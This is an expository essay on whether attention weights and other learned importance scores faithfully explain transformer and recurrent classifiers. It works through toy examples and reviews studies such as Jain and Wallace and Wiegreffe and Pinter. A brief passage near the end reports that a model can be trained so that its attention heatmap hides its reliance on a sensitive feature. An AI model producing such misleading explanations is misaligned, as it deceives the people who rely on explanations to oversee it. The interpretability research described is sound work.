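# Learned importance scores as explanations of attention-based models: what they can and cannot show about model reasoning

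## Attention, importance scores and the claims made for them

A learned importance score is a number, obtained by training a machine-learning model, that people use to judge how much one part of an input mattered to the model's output. The part, called a feature, may be a word of a text, a patch of an image, a column of a table or a sentence of a prompt. Attention weights are the best-known scores of this kind. Models built on the transformer, the design behind large language models, compute them whenever they produce an output. Shading each word of a text by its weight produces a heatmap that looks very much like an account of what the model based its output on. Other scores come from gates and selectors that engineers train together with a classifier, or from separate networks that learn to predict importance.

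Researchers have disputed for years whether these pictures show what mattered. Part of the difficulty is that "mattered" has several precise meanings, which can lead to different answers even in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### How an attention layer turns scores into weights

Attention came into wide use through machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and translated from that, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new mix of them for each word of the translation. These vectors were the hidden states of a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and updates its hidden state at each step. Their network ran in both directions,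 so each word's hidden state held information about the whole sentence, mostly about the words nearby.

The same device serves for classification. In the design that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out, a scoring function $\phi$ compares each hidden state $h_t$ with a query vector $q$ and returns a raw score $e_t$. The softmax function turns the raw scores into weights, the layer forms a weighted sum, and a last layer with learned coefficients $\theta$ turns the sum into a logit, the raw number that the model then converts into a probability:

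$$e_t=\phi(h_t,q),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_s \exp(e_s)},\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \text{logit}=\theta\cdot h_\alpha$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Suppose three tokens (words or pieces of words) have raw scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 10, gives attention weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training adjusts the scoring function, along with the rest of the network, to reduce errors at the task. The standard objective has no term for how informative the weights are to a human reader.

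Because the last layer is linear, the logit splits exactly into one term per position, $\alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)$. Here $h_t$ is the value vector, and $\theta\cdot h_t$, the token's content, is what that vector adds to the logit per unit of attention weight. Suppose three tokens have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and contents 0.1, 3 and −0.5. The logit is then 0.07 + 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.62. Token 1 has the largest weight, but token 2 contributes far more to the logit because token 1's value vector has almost no bearing on the class.

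Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the attention mechanism and, in the same paper, proposed a way to interpret its weights. They plotted the weights as a grid and pointed to the phrase "European Economic Area", where the large weights link "Area" to "zone" although French reverses the word order. They concluded that such a plot shows which source positions counted as more important for each translated word. Translation is a favourable case for this interpretation because a bilingual reader can check whether the linked words translate each other. A classifier of film reviews allows no comparable check.

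### The same operation in a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and built a model, the transformer, around attention. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The raw score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, and the weights mix the values:

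$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Dot products tend to grow in magnitude as $d_k$ increases, and large ones push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small, which slows training. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this.

An attention head is one such computation. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention block, joined their outputs and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. Its encoder, the half that processes the source text, had six layers. Each layer adds the attention output to the attention block's input (a residual connection), then passes the vector at each position separately through a small feed-forward network, which also has a residual connection around it. Information can therefore also reach higher layers through the residual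 connections and feed-forward networks, which have no attention weights.

The older classifier had a single row of attention weights directly before its output. For a twenty-token sentence, this encoder produces 48 grids of 400 weights each, 19,200 in all, and most of them apply to vectors that already blend several tokens. Anyone who wants one heatmap has to pick a layer and a head, or average the weights, before interpreting them.

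Vaswani and colleagues carried the claim over to self-attention, suggesting that it could yield more interpretable models as a "side benefit" and showing heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists interpretability among the advantages of attention, on the ground that the weights show which positions the model treats as relevant, although it qualifies the claim with the word "some".

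### Reference measures of importance

Checking whether a weight tracks importance requires a definition of importance that does not depend on the weights. A few measures recur in the literature. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and $i$ is the feature being studied.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes under a very small change in the feature:

$$g_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

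For text, Jain and Wallace use the absolute value of the derivative with respect to the entry that marks which word fills a position. Gradients take little compute, but they are local. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero because the function is flat at that point.

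In the three-token model, the answer depends on which variables we differentiate the logit with respect to. If we hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to each token's content, we get the attention weights themselves: 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the weights fixed, an attention weight therefore measures exactly how far the logit would move if that position's content changed by one unit. If we differentiate with respect to the raw scores instead, we get −0.36, +0.48 and −0.11, so slightly more attention to token 1 would lower the logit.

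Leave-one-out ablation takes the feature away altogether and records the change:

$$\Delta_i=f(x_{-i})-f(x)$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input without feature $i$. A negative value means that the feature was pushing the output up. Delete a token from the example, let the remaining weights grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again, and the logit changes by +1.21 for token 1, −0.60 for token 2 and +0.12 for token 3. With $L$ for the original logit and $c_i$ for the token's content, the change is

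$$\Delta_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,(L-c_i)}{1-\alpha_i}$$

which makes the reason plain. Token 1 has a content of 0.1, well below the average of 0.62, and it occupies 70 per cent of the mixture. Remove it and two thirds of the whole mixture is token 2. By this measure attention was right to rank token 1 first, but anyone who took the dark shading as a sign that token 1 supported the prediction would have the sign wrong: it was holding the logit down.

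A milder form of deletion sets the token's content to zero and leaves the weights unchanged. The changes are then −0.07, −0.60 and +0.05, so the same token in the same model now has a small effect. Both versions hold the hidden states fixed, whereas deleting a word before the recurrent network runs would also change the hidden states of its neighbours. According to Sarpong and Commey, all such methods depend on an assumption about what the absence of a feature means.

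Leave-one-out has a blind spot of its own. If a review contains two damning phrases and either would settle the verdict, removing one changes nothing, and both score zero. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of feature $i$ at the moment it enters:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

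$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Two redundant phrases now share the credit equally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only scoring method that adds up across features and has the following three properties. The scores, plus a base value, sum to the model's output. A feature absent from the input scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

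Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so people usually estimate them. Exact computation is feasible for three tokens. If the logit of an empty text is set to zero and the weights are renormalised for every subset, the Shapley values are −0.660, 1.695 and −0.415, which sum to 0.62. Token 1 has a strongly negative value because in half of the orders it is added after token 2 and reduces token 2's weight.

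The theorem leaves $v$ open, and the choice of $v$ can determine the scores. Sarpong and Commey give a two-feature example, $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets ½ when measured from a starting point of (0, 0), but the second feature gets all the credit when measured from (1, 0). Neither result is an error, because the two starting points make different comparisons.

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
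|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weight times content | 0.07 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Change in logit on deletion, weights renormalised | +1.21 | −0.60 | +0.12 |
| Change in logit with content set to zero, weights fixed | −0.07 | −0.60 | +0.05 |
| Shapley value, weights renormalised | −0.660 | 1.695 | −0.415 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work differently, in that they grade a set of scores someone already has. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, define them on the probability $m(x)_j$ that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, with $r$ for the top-scored features:

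$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Good importance scores have high comprehensiveness, meaning that the probability drops when the top features are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that it drops little when only those features are kept. The number of features that count as "top" is adjustable. The benchmark either sets it to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked as evidence, or averages the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of features.

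In the example, the logit of 0.62 corresponds to a probability of 0.65. Token 1 ranks highest by attention. Removing it raises the probability to 0.86, for a comprehensiveness of −0.21, and keeping only that token gives a sufficiency of 0.13. Token 2 ranks highest by weight times content, and its comprehensiveness of 0.14 and sufficiency of −0.30 are both better. Attention scores worse even though it identifies the token whose removal has the largest effect, because a feature scores well on these two measures only if it supports the prediction. Like all removal tests, they also involve giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, which can distort the result.

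### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap can convince people even if it misrepresents the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reports the model's reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since nothing about it would prompt the judge to doubt it.

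Suppose the three-token model rates film reviews, a positive logit means a favourable rating, and token 1 is the word "wonderful". Deleting "wonderful" increases this model's confidence in its favourable rating, yet most people would accept the attention heatmap at a glance.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Evidence marked by annotators has the same problem, because it records what a person would have relied on. Even a measured improvement in users' performance is weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and would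 make better decisions, even though the highlights are by design unrelated to how the model decided.

In tests on real models, the scores that agree best with human judgment are not always the ones that best identify the words affecting the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words of film reviews by attention and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. On agreement with human-marked evidence, where 1 is perfect, attention reached 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. On comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the top-scoring words are removed, LIME reached 0.187, attention 0.129 and random scores 0.058. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with the annotators on only five, so attention is not reliably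 plausible either. LIME probably has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it also learns from altered texts.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which heatmaps require, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the third assumption is true, and it fails in the three-token model once the weights renormalise, because each token's effect then depends on which others are present.

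Tests built on such assumptions are much better at refuting a method than at confirming it, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for grading faithfulness by how far a method can be trusted for a given model, task or region of inputs. They would hold attention to the same standard as any other method, despite its reputation for being interpretable by design.

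### What people claim on the strength of a heatmap

"The model attended to this word" can mean at least four things, and much of the argument about attention comes from people switching between them.

The weakest claim is that the model could read the feature. A weight of exactly zero provides some information about this. The transformer's decoder, which writes the output text, blocks each position from reading later ones by setting their raw scores to minus infinity, and the resulting zeros rule out any direct reading in that layer. A positive weight provides little information, because the softmax gives one to every unblocked position. A small weight does not show that the model had no access to a word, since the hidden states of neighbouring positions may carry the same information.

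A stronger claim is that the output depends on the feature. This claim is about what would happen if the feature were different, so supporting it requires an intervention. One deletion that changes the output is enough, provided the change is not merely due to the altered text being odd. All three tokens in the example pass this test. A deletion that changes nothing does not refute the claim, as in the review with two damning phrases.

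Most readers of a heatmap also infer that the output depends more on the dark words than on the pale ones. That claim requires a measure of dependence, with conventions about absence and comparison. In the example, attention and deletion with renormalised weights both rank token 1 first, while weight times content and the Shapley value rank token 2 first. If all three contents were equal and positive, the attention weights would rank the products correctly, but deleting any one token and renormalising would leave the logit unchanged. Measures also disagree outside toy models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

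Even perfect importance scores cannot support the strongest claim, that the heatmap shows how the model reasoned. The earlier product model, $x_1x_2$, and a model that outputs the average, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, both output 1 at (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), both give each feature a Shapley value of ½. Yet the product model requires both features and outputs 0 if either is missing, while the average model adds a separate contribution from each. The scores are exact, but because they are identical for both models, they cannot show which procedure produced the answer.

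## Tests of attention weights as explanations, and the replies

The experiments that shaped this debate date from 2019, and most of them used recurrent classifiers with one attention layer just before the output. Transformers have since displaced such models, so the numbers below don't describe current systems, though the arguments remain relevant. These classifiers are also the most favorable case for treating a heatmap as an explanation, because very little computation separates the attention weights from the prediction.

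Jain and Wallace opened with a film review that their classifier gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. The attention heatmap highlighted the word "waste", from "what a waste of time". They then found another set of attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced the same probability. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would get a different and much stranger explanation of the same prediction.

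"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) proposes two properties that attention weights should have if they are faithful explanations. First, the weights should correlate with other measures of feature importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out scores. Second, different weights should produce different predictions. If they do not, the alternative weights are as plausible an explanation of the prediction as the originals.

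Jain and Wallace ran their tests on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. For comparison, they also trained a simple averaging model, whose encoder processes each word separately, so only the attention layer combines information from different words.

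### Rank correlation with gradients and deletion

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order every pair of words in a text. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both sets minus the share in the opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that 70 per cent of the pairs are in the same order in both sets.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, so each gradient measures how the output responds to a word when its attention weight doesn't change. Across all datasets, the mean tau between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the BiLSTM and between 0.48 and 0.84 for the averaging encoder. The table below shows some of the results. Where a cell has two figures, they are for classes 0 and 1.

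| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
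| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, task 2 (questions about short stories) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The most useful comparison in the table is between the encoders, because the datasets and the attention mechanism are the same. Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem comes from the BiLSTM's hidden states, each of which can carry information from every word in the text. The attention layer weights these hidden states, but the heatmap shows each weight over a single word.

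Kendall's tau could make attention look worse than it is, because it counts every word in a long review, though most hardly matter and their relative order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace concede this but point out that such noise should lower all the correlations alike. Instead, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average, with natural language inference the only exception. Jain and Wallace could not rule out that attention ranks the right few words at the top and puts the rest in the wrong order.

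The choice of measure also matters. In the three-token model, ranking tokens by attention gives the same order as ranking them by how much deleting each one changes the output, if we renormalise the remaining weights (a tau of 1). If we instead set a token's content to zero and leave the weights unchanged, the rankings agree on only two of the three pairs, and tau falls to 0.33.

### Other weights, same output

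To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words, 100 times per text. They recorded the median change in the output, which for a two-class model is the change in probability. For the review with "waste" it was 0.006. The output also barely changed for many other texts, including texts in which one word had held most of the attention.

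They then used an optimiser to search for alternative weights as far as possible from the originals, while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, where small shifts can add up over more possible answers. They measured distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for two that give weight to none of the same words. The search often came close to that maximum, and alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on a few words.

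The diabetes dataset was an exception. When the model judged from a discharge summary that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search found no very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in the record are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, and that the prediction drops sharply when attention shifts away from them. Records of patients without the diagnosis have no comparable words, and for these the search again easily found very different weights that preserved the prediction.

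Arithmetic explains much of this. In the three-token model, whose contents are 0.1, 3 and −0.5, weights of 0, 0.32 and 0.68 give the same logit of 0.62 as the original weights. The token that had most of the attention now has none, and the divergence between the two heatmaps is 0.37. In general, with $c_t$ for the content of token $t$ and $L$ for the logit, a set of weights $w_t$ is equivalent to the original if

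$$w_t\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t=1,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,c_t=L$$

That makes two equations in $T$ unknowns. Unless all the contents are equal, the solutions form a set of $T-2$ dimensions. For three tokens, this set is a line segment from the weights just given to about (0.82, 0.18, 0), and it passes through the original weights. (A softmax cannot produce a weight of exactly zero, but it can come as close as we like.) For an IMDb review of average length, 179 tokens, the set has 177 dimensions, and a tolerance of 0.01 admits still more solutions. Each additional output class adds a constraint, which narrows the set.

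So distant alternatives are almost certain to exist in a two-class model that reads long texts, and we learn little about how any particular model works from finding them. Shuffling the weights, however, can change the prediction even when such alternatives exist. In the three-token model, the five other ways of assigning the same three weights change the probability by between 0.08 and 0.24, so this model would pass the shuffling test even though it has exact alternatives. If one token holds most of the weight and moving that weight almost anywhere makes no difference, the hidden states must have nearly the same content, because the encoder has spread the evidence widely across them. I think failing the shuffling test is more damaging to attention as an explanation than having distant alternatives.

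Later experiments support that diagnosis. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who repeated the shuffling test on recurrent models and also found that shuffling the weights had little effect on the predictions. When they changed the training to make the hidden states differ more from one another, the weights became more faithful.

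### Erasing what the attention layer receives

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank, by importance, the vectors that the attention layer receives. This is an easier test than whether the weights explain the role of the words. They erased vectors using the renormalised deletion already applied to the three-token model, then reran the last layer. Without renormalisation, the vector for the whole text would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training.

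The tested models predicted topic labels for questions or star ratings for reviews, with five or ten classes. Some models attended to words and others to whole sentences. Some had recurrent encoders, some had convolutional encoders that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and some had no encoder.

Tests that erased one vector at a time moderately supported attention weights as a measure of importance. Erasing the vector with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than erasing a randomly chosen one, and where it did not, the two weights tended to be close. But the effects were often tiny, and even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was frequently near zero. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, 84 to 90 per cent of texts kept the same predicted class after either erasure, although a typical text had ten sentences or fewer.

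Serrano and Smith then erased vectors cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. They ranked the vectors by attention weight, by the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of gradient and weight, and at random. Attention usually required fewer erasures than the random order. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, however, the gradient order required fewer erasures than attention for more than half the texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient order required fewer erasures outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

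Part of attention's disadvantage comes from the design of the test. Attention weights have no sign, so they don't distinguish vectors that support the current decision from those that oppose it, while the gradient ranks the supporting vectors first. In the three-token model, erasing by attention removes token 1 first and raises the logit from 0.62 to 1.83, further from a change of decision. Erasing by gradient removes token 2 first and lowers the logit to 0.025, almost to the decision boundary. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test ties importance to the winning class, and that a high weight might instead mark a vector that pushes strongly towards another class. The test is still the right one for readers who take a darkly shaded word as a reason for the decision.

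The results also depended on the encoder. In recurrent models that attended to words, decisions often did not change until most of the vectors had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner in models with convolutional encoders, and sooner still in models with no encoder. In the models with no encoder, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better, but the product of attention and gradients often ranked them better than either alone.

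### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing and did not re-examine them, but they disputed the argument based on alternative weights.

A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and set new weights by hand, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any single model, with one set of parameters, would produce those weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand for a unique explanation, writing that "existence does not entail exclusivity". A classifier that reduces 179 numbers to one can reach the same total in many ways, but the trained model uses one of them, and its attention weights provide "an explanation, not *the* explanation".

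Wiegreffe and Pinter backed their argument with four tests, using the two-class datasets and BiLSTM design from Jain and Wallace's study. In the simplest test, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. On the two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and set both datasets aside, which removes the dataset with the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results.

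Next they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but widely on the negative Diabetes cases, so the distant alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases look less remarkable.

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler model, a small multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and imposed the BiLSTM's attention weights on it. Arbitrary weights should not help the MLP, but the BiLSTM's weights helped on all four remaining datasets, and by more than the weights the MLP learned for itself.

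| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

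The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, which answers their own complaint about weights written in by hand. Here they trained a complete second model to reproduce the first model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. The first term penalises differences in prediction, and the second rewards differences in attention (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions). A larger $\lambda$ pushes the heatmaps further apart.

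Wiegreffe and Pinter found such an adversary on all four datasets, with an F1 score within 0.01 of the original model's and weights that diverged from the original's by 0.4 or more on average. They grant that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they also show that the text-by-text search greatly exaggerated the effect, since a model that must attend by one consistent rule cannot change its weights as much without disturbing its predictions. In an IMDb review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the hand-written alternative put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread noticeable weight over several.

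The adversary's weights guided the MLP poorly on Diabetes, SST and IMDb. On Anemia they did as well as the original weights, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the high share of positive cases and to a few telltale words that an adversary can hardly avoid. They also note that the Anemia adversary stayed closer to the original weights than the other adversaries did. Its divergence from them was still about 0.58 out of a maximum of 0.69, so on this dataset two very different sets of weights guided the MLP about equally well.

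The MLP test shows that the attention weights tend to fall on words that predict the label, but not whether the BiLSTM relied on those words. On IMDb, the adversary that supplied the weights had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's. Yet the words it highlighted were such weak evidence that the MLP did worse with them than with no guidance, 0.700 against 0.863. A complete, accurate model can therefore have a heatmap that gives little weight to the informative words, presumably because its hidden states carry the evidence to wherever it attends. Ordinary training does not push a model in that direction, but nothing in the architecture rules it out. As Bibal and colleagues recount, Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can also exploit this deliberately, by training a model whose heatmap hides its reliance on a sensitive feature.

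### What the alternative weights refute

Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter less about results than about what an explanation has to do. Jacovi and Goldberg, as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace compare explanations of the same prediction and expect them to match. Wiegreffe and Pinter ask whether a different model could make the same predictions by other means.

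The narrower claim that the heatmap records how this model mixed its hidden states is true by construction. It holds even if other weights would have produced the same output, because the heatmap shows the weights the model used.

Suppose the claim is that the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste", and would have given a different output had it attended elsewhere. Every very different set of attention weights that produces the same output is a counterexample. Jain and Wallace were right about this, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results are a reason for caution for anyone looking for one true account of the link between input and output. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues object that the manipulation is meaningless because a network with altered weights no longer counts as a trained model. This objection is too strong, because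 changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed is a standard way to find out what its output depends on, and Serrano and Smith's erasures do the same thing. A fairer objection is that the altered network may behave in ways the original never would, so the result is evidence about the last layer rather than about how the model normally behaves.

The set of equivalent weightings is also more restricted than it first appears. Along the whole line segment of the three-token model, token 1's weight ranges from 0 to 0.82, so the output does not determine it, but token 2's weight stays between 0.18 and 0.32. Every equivalent weighting must give token 2 some weight, because it is the only token whose content exceeds the logit. These ranges are more informative than the heatmap, since they discredit the inference from token 1's dark shading and also show that the output requires token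 2.

The demand for a unique explanation is the weakest part of the original case. If two passages of a review would each justify the verdict, an explanation that cites one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, though they would want the model to highlight both. An incomplete explanation may satisfy someone who wants a reason for the verdict, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know that a particular word played no part, because the model may have relied on that word even if its weight is low.

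Most readers read a heatmap as showing which words matter, and the evidence against attention in recurrent models is strongest for this interpretation. Correlations drop when the encoder mixes words, decisions survive the erasure of most vectors, and an adversary can direct attention to uninformative words without losing accuracy. These findings do not depend on alternative weights.

In a later defence of attention, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ranked the hidden states of each text by attention weight, pooled the states of equal rank across a dataset, and estimated how much information each pool held about the model's output. For a BiLSTM with Bahdanau and colleagues' additive attention, the rankings by attention and by information agreed almost perfectly, with a mean rank correlation (tau) of 0.92,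 in a version that counts errors near the top more heavily. With the scaled dot-product attention used in transformers, the mean across encoders was only 0.45. The agreement held in adversarial models like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, where tau fell by at most 0.09.

This is good evidence that additive attention finds the informative hidden states on average, over many texts. It doesn't show that attention does so for any single prediction, and it covers only hidden states, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge by listing the link back to the input as unfinished work. The adversary result makes this second limit more serious, because the adversary and the original attend to different positions, and in each model those positions hold the information. Both heatmaps can be right about their own model's hidden states without showing which words put the information there.

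Bibal and colleagues report that Grimsley and colleagues argue more broadly that attention weights alone can never give a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the other components. The experiments above support limiting this claim to weights used alone. When Serrano and Smith multiplied the weights by gradients, the resulting order often flipped the decision with fewer erasures than the order based only on weights.

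### Importance measures that disagree with one another

Like their critics, Jain and Wallace accepted that attention should correlate with other measures of importance. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues questioned this premise by checking whether the other measures correlate with each other. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. They tested these measures on a BiLSTM and a small transformer, DistilBERT, using tasks that take either one text or a pair of texts.

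The mean tau among these measures was 0.22, excluding comparisons between methods that share an algorithm. Their mean tau with attention was only slightly lower, at 0.17. For DistilBERT, the measures agreed more with attention (0.16) than with one another (0.09). Attention here means attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per word. Rejecting attention because of low agreement would therefore mean rejecting the other measures too.

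Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the comparison and recommended that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge attention. Two heatmaps can look alike and still have a rank correlation (tau) near zero. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet their average tau was 0.01 because they ranked the unimportant words differently. The researchers also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, and suggest that several rankings may each capture part of what a complex model does.

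The objection is strong for transformers but much weaker for the recurrent, single-text classifiers with which the debate began. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the unrelated methods agreed with one another at between 0.56 and 0.74, while attention agreed with them at only 0.20 to 0.25. LIME does not use gradients, so a shared reliance on gradients cannot explain its agreement with the other methods.

When Neely and colleagues fixed the BiLSTM's attention weights at uniform values in the 2021 study, accuracy barely changed. It was 0.874 with uniform weights and 0.872 with learned ones on IMDb, and 0.823 and 0.826 on SST. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, these models did not need their attention layer, so the poor agreement between its weights and the other methods is weak evidence about models that do need one.

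Some of the disagreement is also estimation error. Between the two papers, Neely and colleagues changed their LIME set-up and increased the number of altered texts used to fit it from 250 to 1,000 per input. LIME's agreement with integrated gradients for the BiLSTM rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDb but fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST, so the number of samples is not the only factor. A low correlation between two importance scores can mean that one of them is unfaithful, that they measure different things, or that one was estimated from too few samples.

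### Single texts and pairs of texts

Much of the argument concerns classifiers that read a single text, and attention may matter less in these models than in others. Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, show that the attention layer in such classifiers works like a gating unit, a component that scales each hidden state up or down before passing it on. In translation, the weights depend on the words produced so far, and in natural language inference they can depend on the other sentence. A single-text classifier has no second input, so its weights depend only on the text it reads.

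Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights in single-text models are not really attention and do not reflect the model's reasoning. The equivalence between these weights and a gate does not prove this, because a gate that shuts out a hidden state also affects the prediction. The experiments are stronger evidence. Altering the weights of a finished single-text model hurt performance more than training the model with altered weights from the start, which suggests that the other layers can adapt to almost any weighting. Bibal and colleagues report that on tasks with a second text, altering the weights significantly degraded performance, and attention appeared to correlate with measures of feature importance.

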